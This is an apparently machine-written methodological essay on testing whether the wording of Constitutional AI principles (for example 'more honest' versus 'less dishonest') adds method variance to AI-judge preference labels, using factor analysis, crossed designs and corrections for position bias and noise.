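# Testing AI feedback principles for wording effects with factor analysis, multitrait-multimethod designs and invariance tests

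## How principles produce preference labels, and what their wording can add

Constitutional AI trains a language-model assistant by having another language model do much of the judging that human raters would otherwise do. Developers write short instructions, or principles, such as "Choose the response that is more honest". The judge model reads a principle and two answers to the same user message, then picks the answer that better fits the principle. Many thousands of these picks, which researchers call AI feedback, then serve as training data for the assistant.

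The same quality can be described in many ways. If a judge model picks different answers when asked which is "more honest" than when asked which is "less dishonest", two phrases most readers would treat as interchangeable, then part of what the assistant learns comes from phrasing. Psychologists have tools for detecting this problem in questionnaires, where answers to negatively worded items can correlate whatever the items are about. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated answers. A multitrait-multimethod design measures several qualities, each in several ways, and compares the results. Tests of measurement invariance check whether a measure works the same way in different groups. All three can be applied to AI feedback with some changes.

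### From principle to training signal

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out the labelling procedure that later work adapts. They had an assistant write a pair of responses to a user message. They then gave a judge model a prompt containing the conversation, one principle, and the two responses marked (A) and (B), ending with the words "The answer is:". To get the label, they converted the judge's log probabilities for (A) and (B) to probabilities and rescaled these to sum to one. For example, log probabilities of −0.5 for (A) and −1.6 for (B) correspond to probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.20, so the label is 0.75 in favour of (A).

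This number is a soft preference label; a hard label would record only that (A) won. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. When they let the judge reason step by step before answering, it usually committed to one option along the way, which pushed the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1, so the team limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. They then used the labels to train a preference model, a network that learns to score any single response, and used reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards high-scoring responses.

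The team wrote 16 principles for this stage, all on harmlessness and related virtues, and drew one at random for each of the 182,831 comparisons, which gave roughly 11,400 labels per principle. Each pair was labeled under only one principle, so we cannot tell from the data whether the judge would have chosen differently under another wording. Any effect of wording on the labels also entered the preference model's training data.

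There were hints that the wording of principles affected the labels. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from preachy or accusatory responses, and behaviour seemed to improve. They also found the preference model more robust with 16 principles than with one. This would be expected if each sentence has quirks that average out, but equally if the sentences cover different kinds of harm. In a footnote, they suggest that an earlier assistant may have become evasive partly because human workers had to pick the more harmful response at each step rather than the more harmless one. None of these observations measures the effect of wording. The first two are qualitative, and the rewritten principles differed from the old ones in content as well as wording.

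### Short principles, long constitutions and rubrics in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the 2022 work, replaced the "list of standalone principles" for its Claude models with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put the document's length at over 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claude models use the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, so Anthropic still uses AI feedback. Anthropic did not describe in the announcement how a judge receives the text when it ranks responses.

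*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a research prompt of this kind. The judge gets Claude's complete constitution and several candidate responses, explains its choice in two or three sentences, and names the best response. The same work also has a model grade every response on separate rubric items, each with its own set of levels. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) orders these formats from general to specific. It treats a constitution as P(R), a probability distribution over grading criteria before anyone has seen the prompt; a rubric for a field such as medicine as P(R|D); and a checklist written for one prompt as P(R|x).

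That notation shows where psychometric tools can work. Factor analysis needs the same question asked about many response pairs. Fixed principles and fixed rubric items meet this condition. A checklist that changes with every prompt does not, because it asks different questions about each pair. A judge that reads 35,000 tokens and returns one verdict produces a single column of data, so there is no other column to correlate it with.

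Single-sentence principles are still common enough in research for the question to matter. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026) has a judge answer A, B or NA for one principle at a time and builds a separate preference dataset for each value. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) collect votes in the same three categories for every principle on every response pair. Other researchers derive principles from existing preference data; *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) lists Inverse Constitutional AI and C3AI as examples. Developers of long constitutions also experiment with phrasing. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's, said one benefit of having such a document is that one can word it a certain way and "see what happens".

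### A documented case of rewording

The clearest public record of wording decisions comes from a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and the organisers turned the most widely supported into a constitution of 75 principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that participants worked with statements of the form "The AI should not do X" because that felt natural, while training principles typically take the form "Choose the response that is more X". The organisers therefore had to translate the statements into principles, which the paper calls "some subjective mapping".

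Some statements were easy to translate into principles. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Prohibitions were harder, and most became principles worded with "least". Three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle that begins "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism" and also covers racist remarks and discrimination. During moderation, the organisers had already expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about users. The corresponding principle in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) favours the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". It ranks responses by how users might perceive them, although the participant had prohibited an act.

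Even a careful translation of a prohibition into a "least" principle changes its logic. If neither response breaks the prohibition, it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Under a "least" principle, the judge must still choose, perhaps based on tone, length, or whatever else the word "least" draws attention to. An NA option makes this forced choice less of a problem, but the 2022 prompt didn't have one.

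Anthropic considered a neutral template that would have left each statement intact and asked the judge to choose the response most consistent with it. The company rejected this template because it departed from a style of constitution already known to work. The October 2026 prompt in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* is similar to the rejected template. It quotes a principle beginning "The AI should" and asks the judge which response adheres to it most.

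*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) lists the translation among the threats to validity and recommends checking such choices with more than one measure and with sensitivity analysis. The paper's results show why these checks are needed. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else held equal. Over half of the public principles encourage something desirable, while Anthropic's focus more on what to avoid. The model trained on the public constitution tended to recast contentious questions in positive terms where the other refused, and the paper links this to the difference in valence. That may be right, but the two constitutions also shared only about half of their concepts. The difference in behaviour can therefore be attributed to the constitutions, but the experiment cannot separate the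 effect of what the principles demand from the effect of how they are phrased.

### Construct, method variance and the basic equation

The *construct* is the quality that a principle is meant to pick out, such as honesty. *Method variance* is variation in the labels that comes from how the construct is measured rather than from the construct itself. When several principles share a source of method variance, such as negative wording, a statistical model can represent that source with its own hidden variable, called a *method factor*. The method factor of interest here is a wording factor.

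Method variance differs from bias as AI researchers often use the word. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as a gap between the judge's probability of preferring a response and the human probability. A judge could give identical labels for "more honest" and "less dishonest", and so show no wording effect, but still be biased because it consistently disagrees with people about honesty. Researchers can test for method variance without human labels, but finding none does not show that the judge agrees with people.

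The basic model splits the judge's tendency to prefer one response into parts:

label tendency = loading × construct + loading × wording factor + residual

In symbols, for response pair i and principle j:

tᵢⱼ = λⱼCᵢ + γⱼWᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here t is the tendency to choose response A over response B. C is how much more of the construct A has than B, and is negative if B has more. W is the pair's position on the wording factor. The loadings λ and γ are how strongly the principle's labels depend on C and W. The residual e contains everything specific to this principle and this pair, including noise. The judge chooses A when t exceeds a threshold τⱼ, and B otherwise.

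Suppose that t, C and W each have a variance of 1 and that C and W are uncorrelated. If λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.4 for "less dishonest", the construct accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance, the wording factor for 0.4² = 0.16, and the residual for the remaining 0.35. Suppose also that A is more honest than B by one standard deviation (C = 1), but the wording factor favours B by two (W = −2). Leaving out the residual, t = 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so with a threshold of zero the judge picks B. Under "more honest", with the same λ and no dependence on this wording factor, t = 0.7 and the judge picks A.

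W has to vary from pair to pair. For example, negative wordings might lead a judge to look for faults, which would favour the shorter response because it has fewer places to find one. W would then follow the difference in length. The same factor would enter the labels for "less harmful", and if its loading there were also 0.4, the two principles would correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 even if honesty and harmlessness were uncorrelated across the pairs. A wording effect that pushes every pair equally towards the first option shifts the threshold and does not add to this correlation.

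W in the equation may include more than the effect of wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as logically equivalent, but suggests that people may endorse them to different degrees. The two may not be equivalent, since a response that withholds an awkward fact may deceive nobody and still fall short of honesty as many people understand it. A judge that labels pairs that include such a response differently under the two principles may be interpreting both correctly, but a factor model would still count the difference as part of W.

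### From survey respondents to response pairs

In a questionnaire study, the data table has a row for each person and a column for each item, but with AI feedback the rows and columns represent other things.

| In a questionnaire study | In AI feedback |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Response pair |
| Item | Principle |
| Answer | Preference label |
| Trait of the respondent | Difference between two responses, as judged |
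| Group of respondents, or method of asking | Judge model, or prompt format |

The prompt format is everything in the judge's prompt except the principle and the responses, including the instructions, the answer symbols and the order of the options. Depending on the research question, an analyst can treat two judge models as groups, like two countries that answered the same survey, or as methods, like two instruments measuring the same thing.

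The fourth row of the table is the easiest to misread. A factor called honesty in these data describes how two responses differ in honesty, not how honest the judge model is. Giving a language model a personality questionnaire is a separate exercise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of preference training, the label depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. The hidden variable C is a difference of this kind, so it changes sign when the responses are swapped, and its spread depends on the pairs in the dataset. If a developer collects pairs that hardly differ in honesty, the honesty loading will drop even if the principle and the judge stay the same.

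Anthropic used the same prompts to train on its public constitution and its standard one. It later said this was probably a mistake, because some of the public principles were irrelevant to the prompts. A survey researcher would hesitate to ask people without children about their parenting, but a judge model without an NA option gives a label even when the principle doesn't apply. That label can reflect only wording, position and noise.

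Clifford and colleagues found that, with the text of the principles fixed, different models voted for the same response 73.0 per cent of the time, counting only cases where both considered the principle applicable. On the same measure, a single model agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time. Close to a fifth of votes therefore differ even when the judge and the wording stay the same, and a wording effect has to be distinguished from that variation.

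### A running example with nine principles

Actual constitutions make poor test material because their principles combine several qualities and phrasings. One of Anthropic's older principles covers dishonesty, abuse, harm, misleading content and bad faith in a single sentence. Another combines a request for the less harmful response with a reference to what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. But their wording can be separated into three forms that developers use: a positive one, a negative one, and one that refers to an exemplary person. Crossing these forms with three constructs gives nine principles.

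| Construct | Positive form | Negative form | Person form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Choose the response that is more honest. | Choose the response that is less dishonest. | Choose the response that an honest person would more likely give. |
| Harmlessness | Choose the response that is more harmless. | Choose the response that is less harmful. | Choose the response that a harmless person would more likely give. |
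| Helpfulness | Choose the response that is more helpful. | Choose the response that is less unhelpful. | Choose the response that a helpful person would more likely give. |

One judge model labels every response pair under all nine principles. Unlike many negative questionnaire items, the negative forms need no reverse scoring, because the less dishonest response should also be the more honest one. A principle worded "Choose the more dishonest response" would need reverse scoring.

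The wordings in the grid are not fully parallel. "Harmless" already contains a negation, and "less harmful" is more natural English than "more harmless", but hardly anyone would write "less unhelpful". An odd label under the "less unhelpful" principle could come from its negative form or from its awkwardness.

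## Collecting labels so that wording effects can be seen

A wording effect can be seen only when the wording changes and everything else stays the same. Existing preference data rarely meet this condition. The 2022 Constitutional AI dataset does not, because it uses only one principle per response pair. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) has a milder form of the same problem. It gives judge models 880 items under reworded instructions, but each item appears under only two of five templates, and different pairs of templates got different items. The data can show that rewording changes verdicts, but not which template gives steadier verdicts.

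A crossed design avoids this by having every judge model label every response pair under every principle in every prompt format. The table shows one such design for the nine principles in the running example.

| What varies | Levels | What the variation makes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Response pair | 1,000, each from a different user message | Differences in the construct |
| Construct | 3 | Whether the labels separate the qualities |
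| Wording form | 3 | Effects of phrasing |
| Judge model | 3, from different developers | Effects peculiar to one judge |
| Instructions and answer symbols | 2 sets | Effects of the rest of the prompt |
| Order of the two responses | 2 | Position bias |
| Repeated run | 2 | The judge's own noise |

Response order is part of the prompt format, but it has its own row because it can make unrelated principles look related. The full design needs 216,000 calls, somewhat more than the number of comparisons in the 2022 study. Repeating only 200 of the 1,000 pairs reduces the number of calls to 129,600.

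Each principle needs a separate call, with no other principles or answers in the context, because a judge that answers all nine in one prompt may make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that very high consistency between items can be a sign of this.

### Why a condition held fixed stays invisible

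*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes the case for varying the wording rather than choosing one good sentence and collecting more data. It examines reliability statistics that AI evaluators have borrowed from educational testing. These statistics divide the variation in a table of scores among the things that vary in it. If one judge produced the whole table under one prompt, neither the judge nor the prompt varies, so the statistics can't attribute any variation to them alone. Their errors are counted in the variation credited to the responses, the checklist items or the remainder.

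Zhu tested this with KR-20, a coefficient of internal consistency that rises when responses that satisfy one item on a yes-or-no checklist tend to satisfy the others too. The test used 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Zhu built the answers by including or omitting elements, and so knew the correct verdict for every element. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.72 per cent of the elements wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones, so the coefficient reflected a property of the answers rather than the reliability of the judge.

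The two numbers match so closely partly by luck. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within certain responses, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left in the data, the uncertainty interval for the difference runs from −0.073 to 0.074.

In the simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72 per cent and changed only how much the responses differed in the share of elements they contained. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when every response had the same underlying share to 0.68 when the shares differed most. A judge with twice the error rate of another could get almost the same coefficient (0.457 against 0.451) if the responses it judged were more varied.

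If "more honest" is the only wording used for the honesty principle, the judge's reaction to those two words affects every honesty label and can't be separated from honesty in the data. Any coefficient computed from the labels, including the honesty loading, also depends on how much the collected pairs differ in honesty.

Zhu proposes having the judge score the same responses under several phrasings of the instruction. In one simulated case the judge always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so repeated runs would have suggested perfect reliability. Scoring under several phrasings still recovered the variance due to phrasing, with an average estimate of 0.177. But with three phrasings, the estimates from single simulated studies had a standard deviation of 0.183, so any one of them is nearly useless. An analyst with one positive, one negative and one person-form sentence can test whether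 those three differ, but needs many more to estimate how much wordings differ in general.

Extra response pairs also can't make up for too few wordings or judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a single judge giving scores from 0 to 5 could not rank AI systems with a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench, a set of test questions, however many questions it scored. Adding questions doesn't reduce disagreement between judges about which systems are better. This limit nearly disappeared when the judges compared two responses instead of scoring one. That is encouraging for preference labels, but the result concerns differences between judges and may not hold for differences between wordings.

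### Writing wordings that match

The easiest way to get matched wordings is to fix a few sentence frames and put every wording form into each. For example, "more honest" and "less dishonest" can both complete "Choose the response that is ..." and "Of the two responses, pick the one that is ...". If labels change between frames, the sentence structure has an effect. If they change between "more honest" and "less dishonest" in every frame, the cause is the negation or the word "dishonest". With three frames, the nine principles become 27 and the number of calls triples.

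Bellibatlu and colleagues use a program to check four properties of their templates. Two matched wordings must:

- offer the same set of answers;
- attach each answer to the same conclusion;
- use vocabulary from the same task;
- differ by more than a trivial edit.

The check on direction guards against an error that occurred in an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn. One template asked the opposite question, which made every judge look less stable than it was. "Choose the more dishonest response" would have the same effect if the analyst forgot to reverse its labels.

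Wordings can pass all four checks and still differ in how hard they are to read. Some JudgeSense pairs differ by 3.7 school grades in reading level. "Less unhelpful" in the running example has this problem. Researchers can have people rate how natural each principle sounds, then check whether unusual labels go with awkward sentences or with negative ones.

It is harder to check whether two wordings mean the same thing, and a program cannot settle it. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured this in three ways for reworded judge prompts. Three annotators rated whether each pair of prompts asked for the same task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100. Three language models rated the similarity at about 80 per cent. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.93 out of 1, but it did not predict whether a judge would give the same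 verdicts under two prompts (r = −0.11). Subasic and colleagues conclude that judges respond to surface features. They may be right, but almost all the automatic similarity scores lay between 0.92 and 0.95 and, for the reason Zhu gives, a measure that varies so little can't predict much.

A more informative check is to give people the same task under the same rewordings. Subasic and colleagues did this with ten annotators and 650 data points. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.80 among people. For the judge models, it was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same and averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table when the prompt changed (the text gives 0.24). The rewordings therefore affected the models much more than the people. Some rewordings also changed the role description or the instructions for answering, so the drop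 reflects both wording and prompt format.

Even this doesn't prove that two principles have the same meaning, which would require the same response to be the right choice under both for every possible pair of responses. If careful readers choose differently under the two principles on even one pair, the meanings differ, but no finite number of pairs can confirm that they are the same. The judge's own labels can't settle the question, because changes in those labels are what the study is meant to explain.

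In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave models reworded personality questionnaires and reworded descriptions of the people the models were to play. They accept that nobody can verify equivalence exhaustively, and their materials show how easily rewording can change meaning. One description is of a woman who will "sometimes procrastinate on financial reviews". In a variant meant to be equivalent, she has financial struggles and lives under "the heavy weight of economic pressure". A model that answers a question about worry differently for these two descriptions has read them correctly.

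It helps to include response pairs for which two wordings of a principle might reasonably lead to different labels, such as the earlier case of a response that withholds an awkward fact. If "more honest" and "less dishonest" give different labels mainly on such pairs, the wordings probably differ in meaning. If the labels also differ on pairs where human annotators choose the same response under both wordings, phrasing is the better explanation.

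### How response order can imitate a shared quality

Suppose a judge ignores the content of the responses and picks the first one 70 per cent of the time. Its labels contain no information about honesty or harmlessness, but those for the two principles may still correlate, depending on how the analyst ordered the responses.

To compute a correlation, the analyst has to code each choice as 1 or 0. The analyst picks one response in each pair at random and calls it X. The label is 1 if the judge chooses X and 0 if it chooses the other response. X comes first in half the pairs.

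If each pair keeps the same order for all principles, then in the pairs with X first the judge chooses X with probability 0.7 under each principle. Two principles both choose X with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58 per cent of the time. In the pairs with X second the two numbers swap places and the agreement is again 58 per cent. Since half the labels are 1 under each principle, there is a simple formula:

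correlation = 2 × agreement − 1 = 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16

So every principle correlates at 0.16 with every other. A factor analysis would yield one common factor for all nine, which an analyst might mistake for general quality.

If the analyst randomizes the order separately for each call, X is equally likely to be first or second each time. The judge then chooses X half the time under each principle, regardless of its choices under the others, so agreement between principles is 50 per cent and the correlation is zero.

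A correlation of 0.16 results when the pull towards the first response is equally strong on every pair. Suppose instead that, under every principle, the judge always picks the first response on the same 70 per cent of pairs and the second on the other 30 per cent. Any two principles then correlate at 1 if the order is fixed, but still at zero if each call uses a fresh order.

The bias toward the first response varies a good deal between judges. In Yagubyan's small study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won the majority of repeated trials on 72 per cent of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and on 59 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini. Anand found that an AI system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. If that advantage were the same on every pair, it would add less than 0.01 to the correlations. How often judges reverse a particular choice when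 the order changes is a separate question for invariance tests.

A fresh order removes the false correlation but leaves the bias in the labels as noise. Collecting labels in both orders and averaging them is better, but requires twice as many labels. Suppose the log odds for X (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other response's) are 1.1 when X comes first and −0.3 when it comes second. The average, 0.4, is the judge's preference for X. Half the difference, 0.7, is the judge's bias towards the first position. This calculation is exact if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

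Judges can also favour an answer word, and reversing the question exposes this in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) examines how readily 16 models decide to act, and separates each model's threshold for acting from its bias towards the word "No". Four models looked cautious under the original wording mainly because of this bias. Nearly all the models still looked cautious under five rephrasings that kept the direction of the question, so only reversed wordings could distinguish caution from a bias towards "No". The study tested decisions about acting, not preference labels, but an instruction such as "Choose the more dishonest response" can likewise reveal a judge's bias towards the symbol (A).

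### What counts as a 1

Developers often have a human choice for each response pair. Coding a label as 1 when the judge agrees with that choice can remove the correlations the analyst is looking for.

If two principles each produce labels that match the human choice on 90 per cent of pairs, and their mismatches are independent, both match on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of pairs and both miss on 1 per cent. Their labels therefore agree on 82 per cent of pairs.

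The correlation depends on how the labels are coded, even when the labels themselves and their 82 per cent agreement stay the same. If 1 means "matches the human choice", the correlation is zero because the two principles' mismatches are independent. If 1 means "chose X", with X a randomly designated response as before, half the labels are 1 and the formula gives 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64.

Coding by the human choice amounts to making the human favourite X in every pair. Human preference is then constant across pairs, so it adds no variance, and correlations between principles reflect only whether they fail on the same pairs. That can be worth studying, for example to see whether negative principles share their mistakes. But a correlation of zero under this coding does not show that two principles measure different qualities. This matters for reading the results of C3AI, because the same question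 arises about how it coded choices.

The same thing happens, to a smaller degree, whenever the responses designated X share a feature, such as being the longer of the pair or coming from the newer model. The analyst should choose X at random once for each pair and keep that choice for all principles, judges, formats and runs. The order in which the judge sees the responses should be randomized separately.

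### Choices, probabilities and repeated runs

The table can record a judge's answer as a choice or as a probability. If the judge assigns X a probability of 0.55 under one principle and 0.95 under another, the choice is X both times, so recording only choices would lose the difference.

Recording only choices also shrinks correlations. If the tendencies behind two sets of labels follow a bell-shaped distribution and both thresholds are at its middle, a correlation of r between the tendencies becomes (2/π) × arcsin(r) between the choices. When two principles each have a loading of 0.7 on the same construct, their tendencies correlate at 0.49 but their choices at only 0.33. The wording factor from the earlier example, with loadings of 0.4, gave a correlation of 0.16 between tendencies, which shrinks to 0.10 between choices. This is less than the 0.16 that position bias produces with a fixed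 order. Correlations designed for binary data can correct the shrinkage but not the position bias.

Probabilities also have drawbacks. When a judge reasons before it answers, the reasoning has usually determined its choice by the time it gives the probabilities, as the 2022 study found. Some providers do not reveal probabilities. Models also put some probability on words that are not among the options, 10 to 15 per cent in most of the models that Schwager and colleagues tested and over 30 per cent in two. The analyst has to rescale the rest. A model's most probable first word may also not match the answer it would write out in full. Where probabilities are available, it makes sense to store them alongside the choices and to analyse the log odds, which have no upper or lower limit. NA answers, refusals and unreadable outputs each need a separate code, since none of them is a preference for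 the other response.

When the labels are choices, the design also needs repeated runs, because a judge can choose differently even when the prompt is the same. Yagubyan put each of 29 comparisons to two OpenAI models 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6 per cent of the runs went against the majority. The test was hard because the responses were deliberately close in quality. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95 per cent probability.

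Too few runs make wording effects look larger than they are. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, worked out by how much. They crossed 40 response pairs with 48 reworded prompts, both orders and four runs, and split the chance that two verdicts disagree into parts for prompt, order, their interaction, and run-to-run noise. With K prompts and R runs, a direct calculation overstates the prompt part by

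(K − 1) / (2KR) × run-to-run noise

For the judge Qwen3.6-27B at its normal level of randomness, the noise was 0.354. The direct calculation gave 0.0546 for the prompt part, but 47/384 × 0.354 = 0.0433 of that came from noise and only 0.0113 from the prompts. The correction compares separate runs of the same prompt, so it needs at least two runs per prompt. Most wording studies should spend their money on two runs of many pairs rather than 11 runs of a few, because the aim is to estimate the noise, not to settle each verdict.

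Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls randomness, to zero doesn't solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues did so, Qwen's run-to-run noise almost vanished, but the corrected prompt part rose from 0.011 to 0.054. A judge that had varied between two answers under every wording now settled on one answer for each wording, and which answer it gave depended on the wording. Lin adds that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, because of rounding in parallel computation or because the provider updated the model. Lin treats agreement between repeated runs and agreement between rewordings as two kinds of reliability and asks researchers to measure both.

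A noisy judge can also hide a wording effect. In JudgeSense, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on 63.0 per cent of items when the prompt was repeated and on 62.8 per cent when it was reworded. The difference is almost zero, but the judge's ratings already changed on 37 per cent of items when the prompt stayed the same, which could hide an effect of rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a judge on a task where it agrees with itself on fewer than 90 per cent of items.

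Repeated runs are worthless if the software returns a stored answer. Anand found from the response identifiers in the log that 99.8 per cent of the repeated calls had at first returned exact copies from a cache, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Lin suggests switching off the cache or adding a unique code to each prompt. Switching off the cache is cleaner, because adding a code slightly changes the prompt.

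### Clustering by user message

The 1,000 pairs in the example come from 1,000 user messages. Many datasets instead include several responses to each message and every possible pair of those responses. Four responses give six pairs, so 1,000 messages give 6,000 rows, but rows from the same message are not independent. They share a topic, so a principle that doesn't apply to the message doesn't apply to any of its pairs. They also share responses. If A is more honest than B by one unit and B is more honest than C by two, then A is more honest than C by three, so the third pair adds no new information about honesty.

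When each message supplies m pairs and the outcome has correlation ρ between pairs from the same message, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the pairs were independent. For example, if the outcome is whether two principles agree, with six pairs per message and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2, so the 6,000 rows are worth about 3,000 independent ones.

The usual remedy is to resample whole messages. The analyst draws 1,000 messages with replacement, takes all of each message's labels (every pair, principle, judge, order and run), recomputes the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty interval. Zhu resamples questions in the same way, which is why the interval around the two KR-20 values is so wide.

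Judges cluster too, because models from one developer share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 judges in JudgeSense come from a single company. When Bellibatlu and colleagues adjusted for this clustering, the standard errors of their averages grew by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63, and the effect of rewording exceeded their threshold for practical importance on two of the four tasks instead of all four. Three judges from one developer give much weaker evidence that an effect is general than three from different developers.

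### A first look: dividing up the variation

Before fitting any factor model, the analyst can estimate how much of the variation in the labels is associated with each part of the design. Schwager and colleagues provide a useful example from a neighbouring field. They had 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, answer two personality questionnaires while playing one of five personas. They used five variants of each of four prompt components: the persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options. They reworded the persona descriptions themselves and took or adapted most of the other variants from published research. Crossing the five personas with all the variants gives 3,125 prompts for each model and item.

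For every prompt they recorded how the model spread its probability over the five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then measured the distance between any two of these distributions as the amount of probability that would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps it would have to move. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between all prompts, divided by the number of prompts. To find the share that belongs to a component such as the option symbols, they computed the variation that remains among prompts with the same symbols:

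share of component = (total variation − variation within its levels) / total variation

Only the persona ought to change the answers, so they counted the other four shares as artifacts:

artifact share of explained variation = sum of the four artifact shares / (sum of the four artifact shares + persona share)

If the persona explains 30 per cent of the variation and the four artifacts together explain 40, the artifact share is 40/70, or 57 per cent.

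On the longer questionnaire, prompt changes that were not meant to alter the content moved the answers by an average of half a step to a full step, depending on the model. In most models, the task instruction and the option symbols affected the answers more than the wording of the persona or the item did. The artifact share was above 50 per cent for many items, even for some in the 14-billion-parameter models.

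These percentages are weak evidence about preference labels. They come from small models answering questionnaires as a persona, whereas a judge compares two concrete responses. The artifact share also depends on how much the five personas differ in personality, just as KR-20 depends on the spread of the responses. The personas are short sketches of hobbies and habits, which may have little to do with the traits in the questionnaires, and when trait differences are small, any artifact makes up a larger share. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge this.

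Before the method can work on preference labels, it needs to measure wording effects separately for each response pair. Schwager and colleagues measure only overall shifts, such as a set of symbols that moves answers towards "agree" across all personas. When X is designated at random, it has nothing in common from one pair to the next, so a principle cannot shift labels towards X overall. The share for wording would be close to zero even if "less dishonest" reversed the choice on a third of the pairs. Wording effects in preference data are interactions between wording and response pair, which this partition leaves unexplained. Feng and colleagues capture them by computing the prompt part for each response pair and then averaging.

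With randomly designated responses, agreement rates are enough for a rough version. Suppose that, for honesty, one judge agrees with itself on 90 per cent of pairs when the same principle is repeated and on 85 per cent when the wording changes from positive to negative. The formula from the position example turns these into correlations of 0.80 and 0.70. The variation in the labels then divides as follows:

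| Part of the variation | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Common to both wordings | 0.70 | 70% |
| Specific to one wording, but repeatable | 0.80 − 0.70 | 10% |
| Run-to-run noise | 1 − 0.80 | 20% |

The wording accounts for 10/80, or 12.5 per cent, of the repeatable variation. If the responses appear in the same order in all these runs, position bias inflates the part common to both wordings. The analyst should therefore compare runs with independently drawn orders or use labels averaged over both orders.

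Real figures may be close to this example. On the JudgeSense task in which judges pick the better of two responses, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 4.5 percentage points more than repetition alone would. By the same arithmetic, this is about 9 per cent of the variation. The JudgeSense templates never switch between positive and negative forms, so principles that do might show more. A share of this size could come from one wording factor that affects all negative principles alike, or from unrelated quirks of individual sentences. Only correlations between the principles can show whether "less dishonest" and "less harmful" deviate on the same response pairs, as they would if they shared a wording factor.

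## Exploring which principles produce similar labels

Exploratory factor analysis is a way to find a few factors that would roughly reproduce the correlations between all the principles' labels. The analyst doesn't have to say beforehand which principles belong together. If "less dishonest" and "less harmful" share a wording factor, it should affect these correlations, but whether the analyst finds it depends on how strong it is and on settings that statistical software often chooses by default.

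### Correlations between two-way choices

Choices correlate less strongly than the tendencies behind them, and a tetrachoric correlation reverses this shrinkage. It assumes that each principle has a bell-shaped tendency with a threshold. From the number of pairs on which the judge chose X under both principles, under neither, or under only one, it estimates how strongly the two tendencies correlate. If the judge chooses X half the time under each principle, the estimate has a simple form:

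tetrachoric correlation = sin(π/2 × correlation between choices)

Choices made under two principles with loadings of 0.7 on the same construct correlated at 0.326, which the formula converts back to 0.49.

In *Exercise 8 Fitting a single-factor model to dichotomous questionnaire data*, Brown considers tetrachoric correlations more appropriate when people had to answer yes or no but their agreement varies by degree. Preference labels are similar because the judge's log odds also vary by degree. An analyst who has the log odds can correlate them directly.

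The correction makes the estimates less precise. For evenly split labels, a tetrachoric correlation near zero has a standard error of about π/(2√n), which is 0.05 with 1,000 response pairs and 0.09 with 300. In the running example, the wording factor produces a correlation of 0.16 between two negative principles. That is about three standard errors from zero with 1,000 pairs, but less than two with 300.

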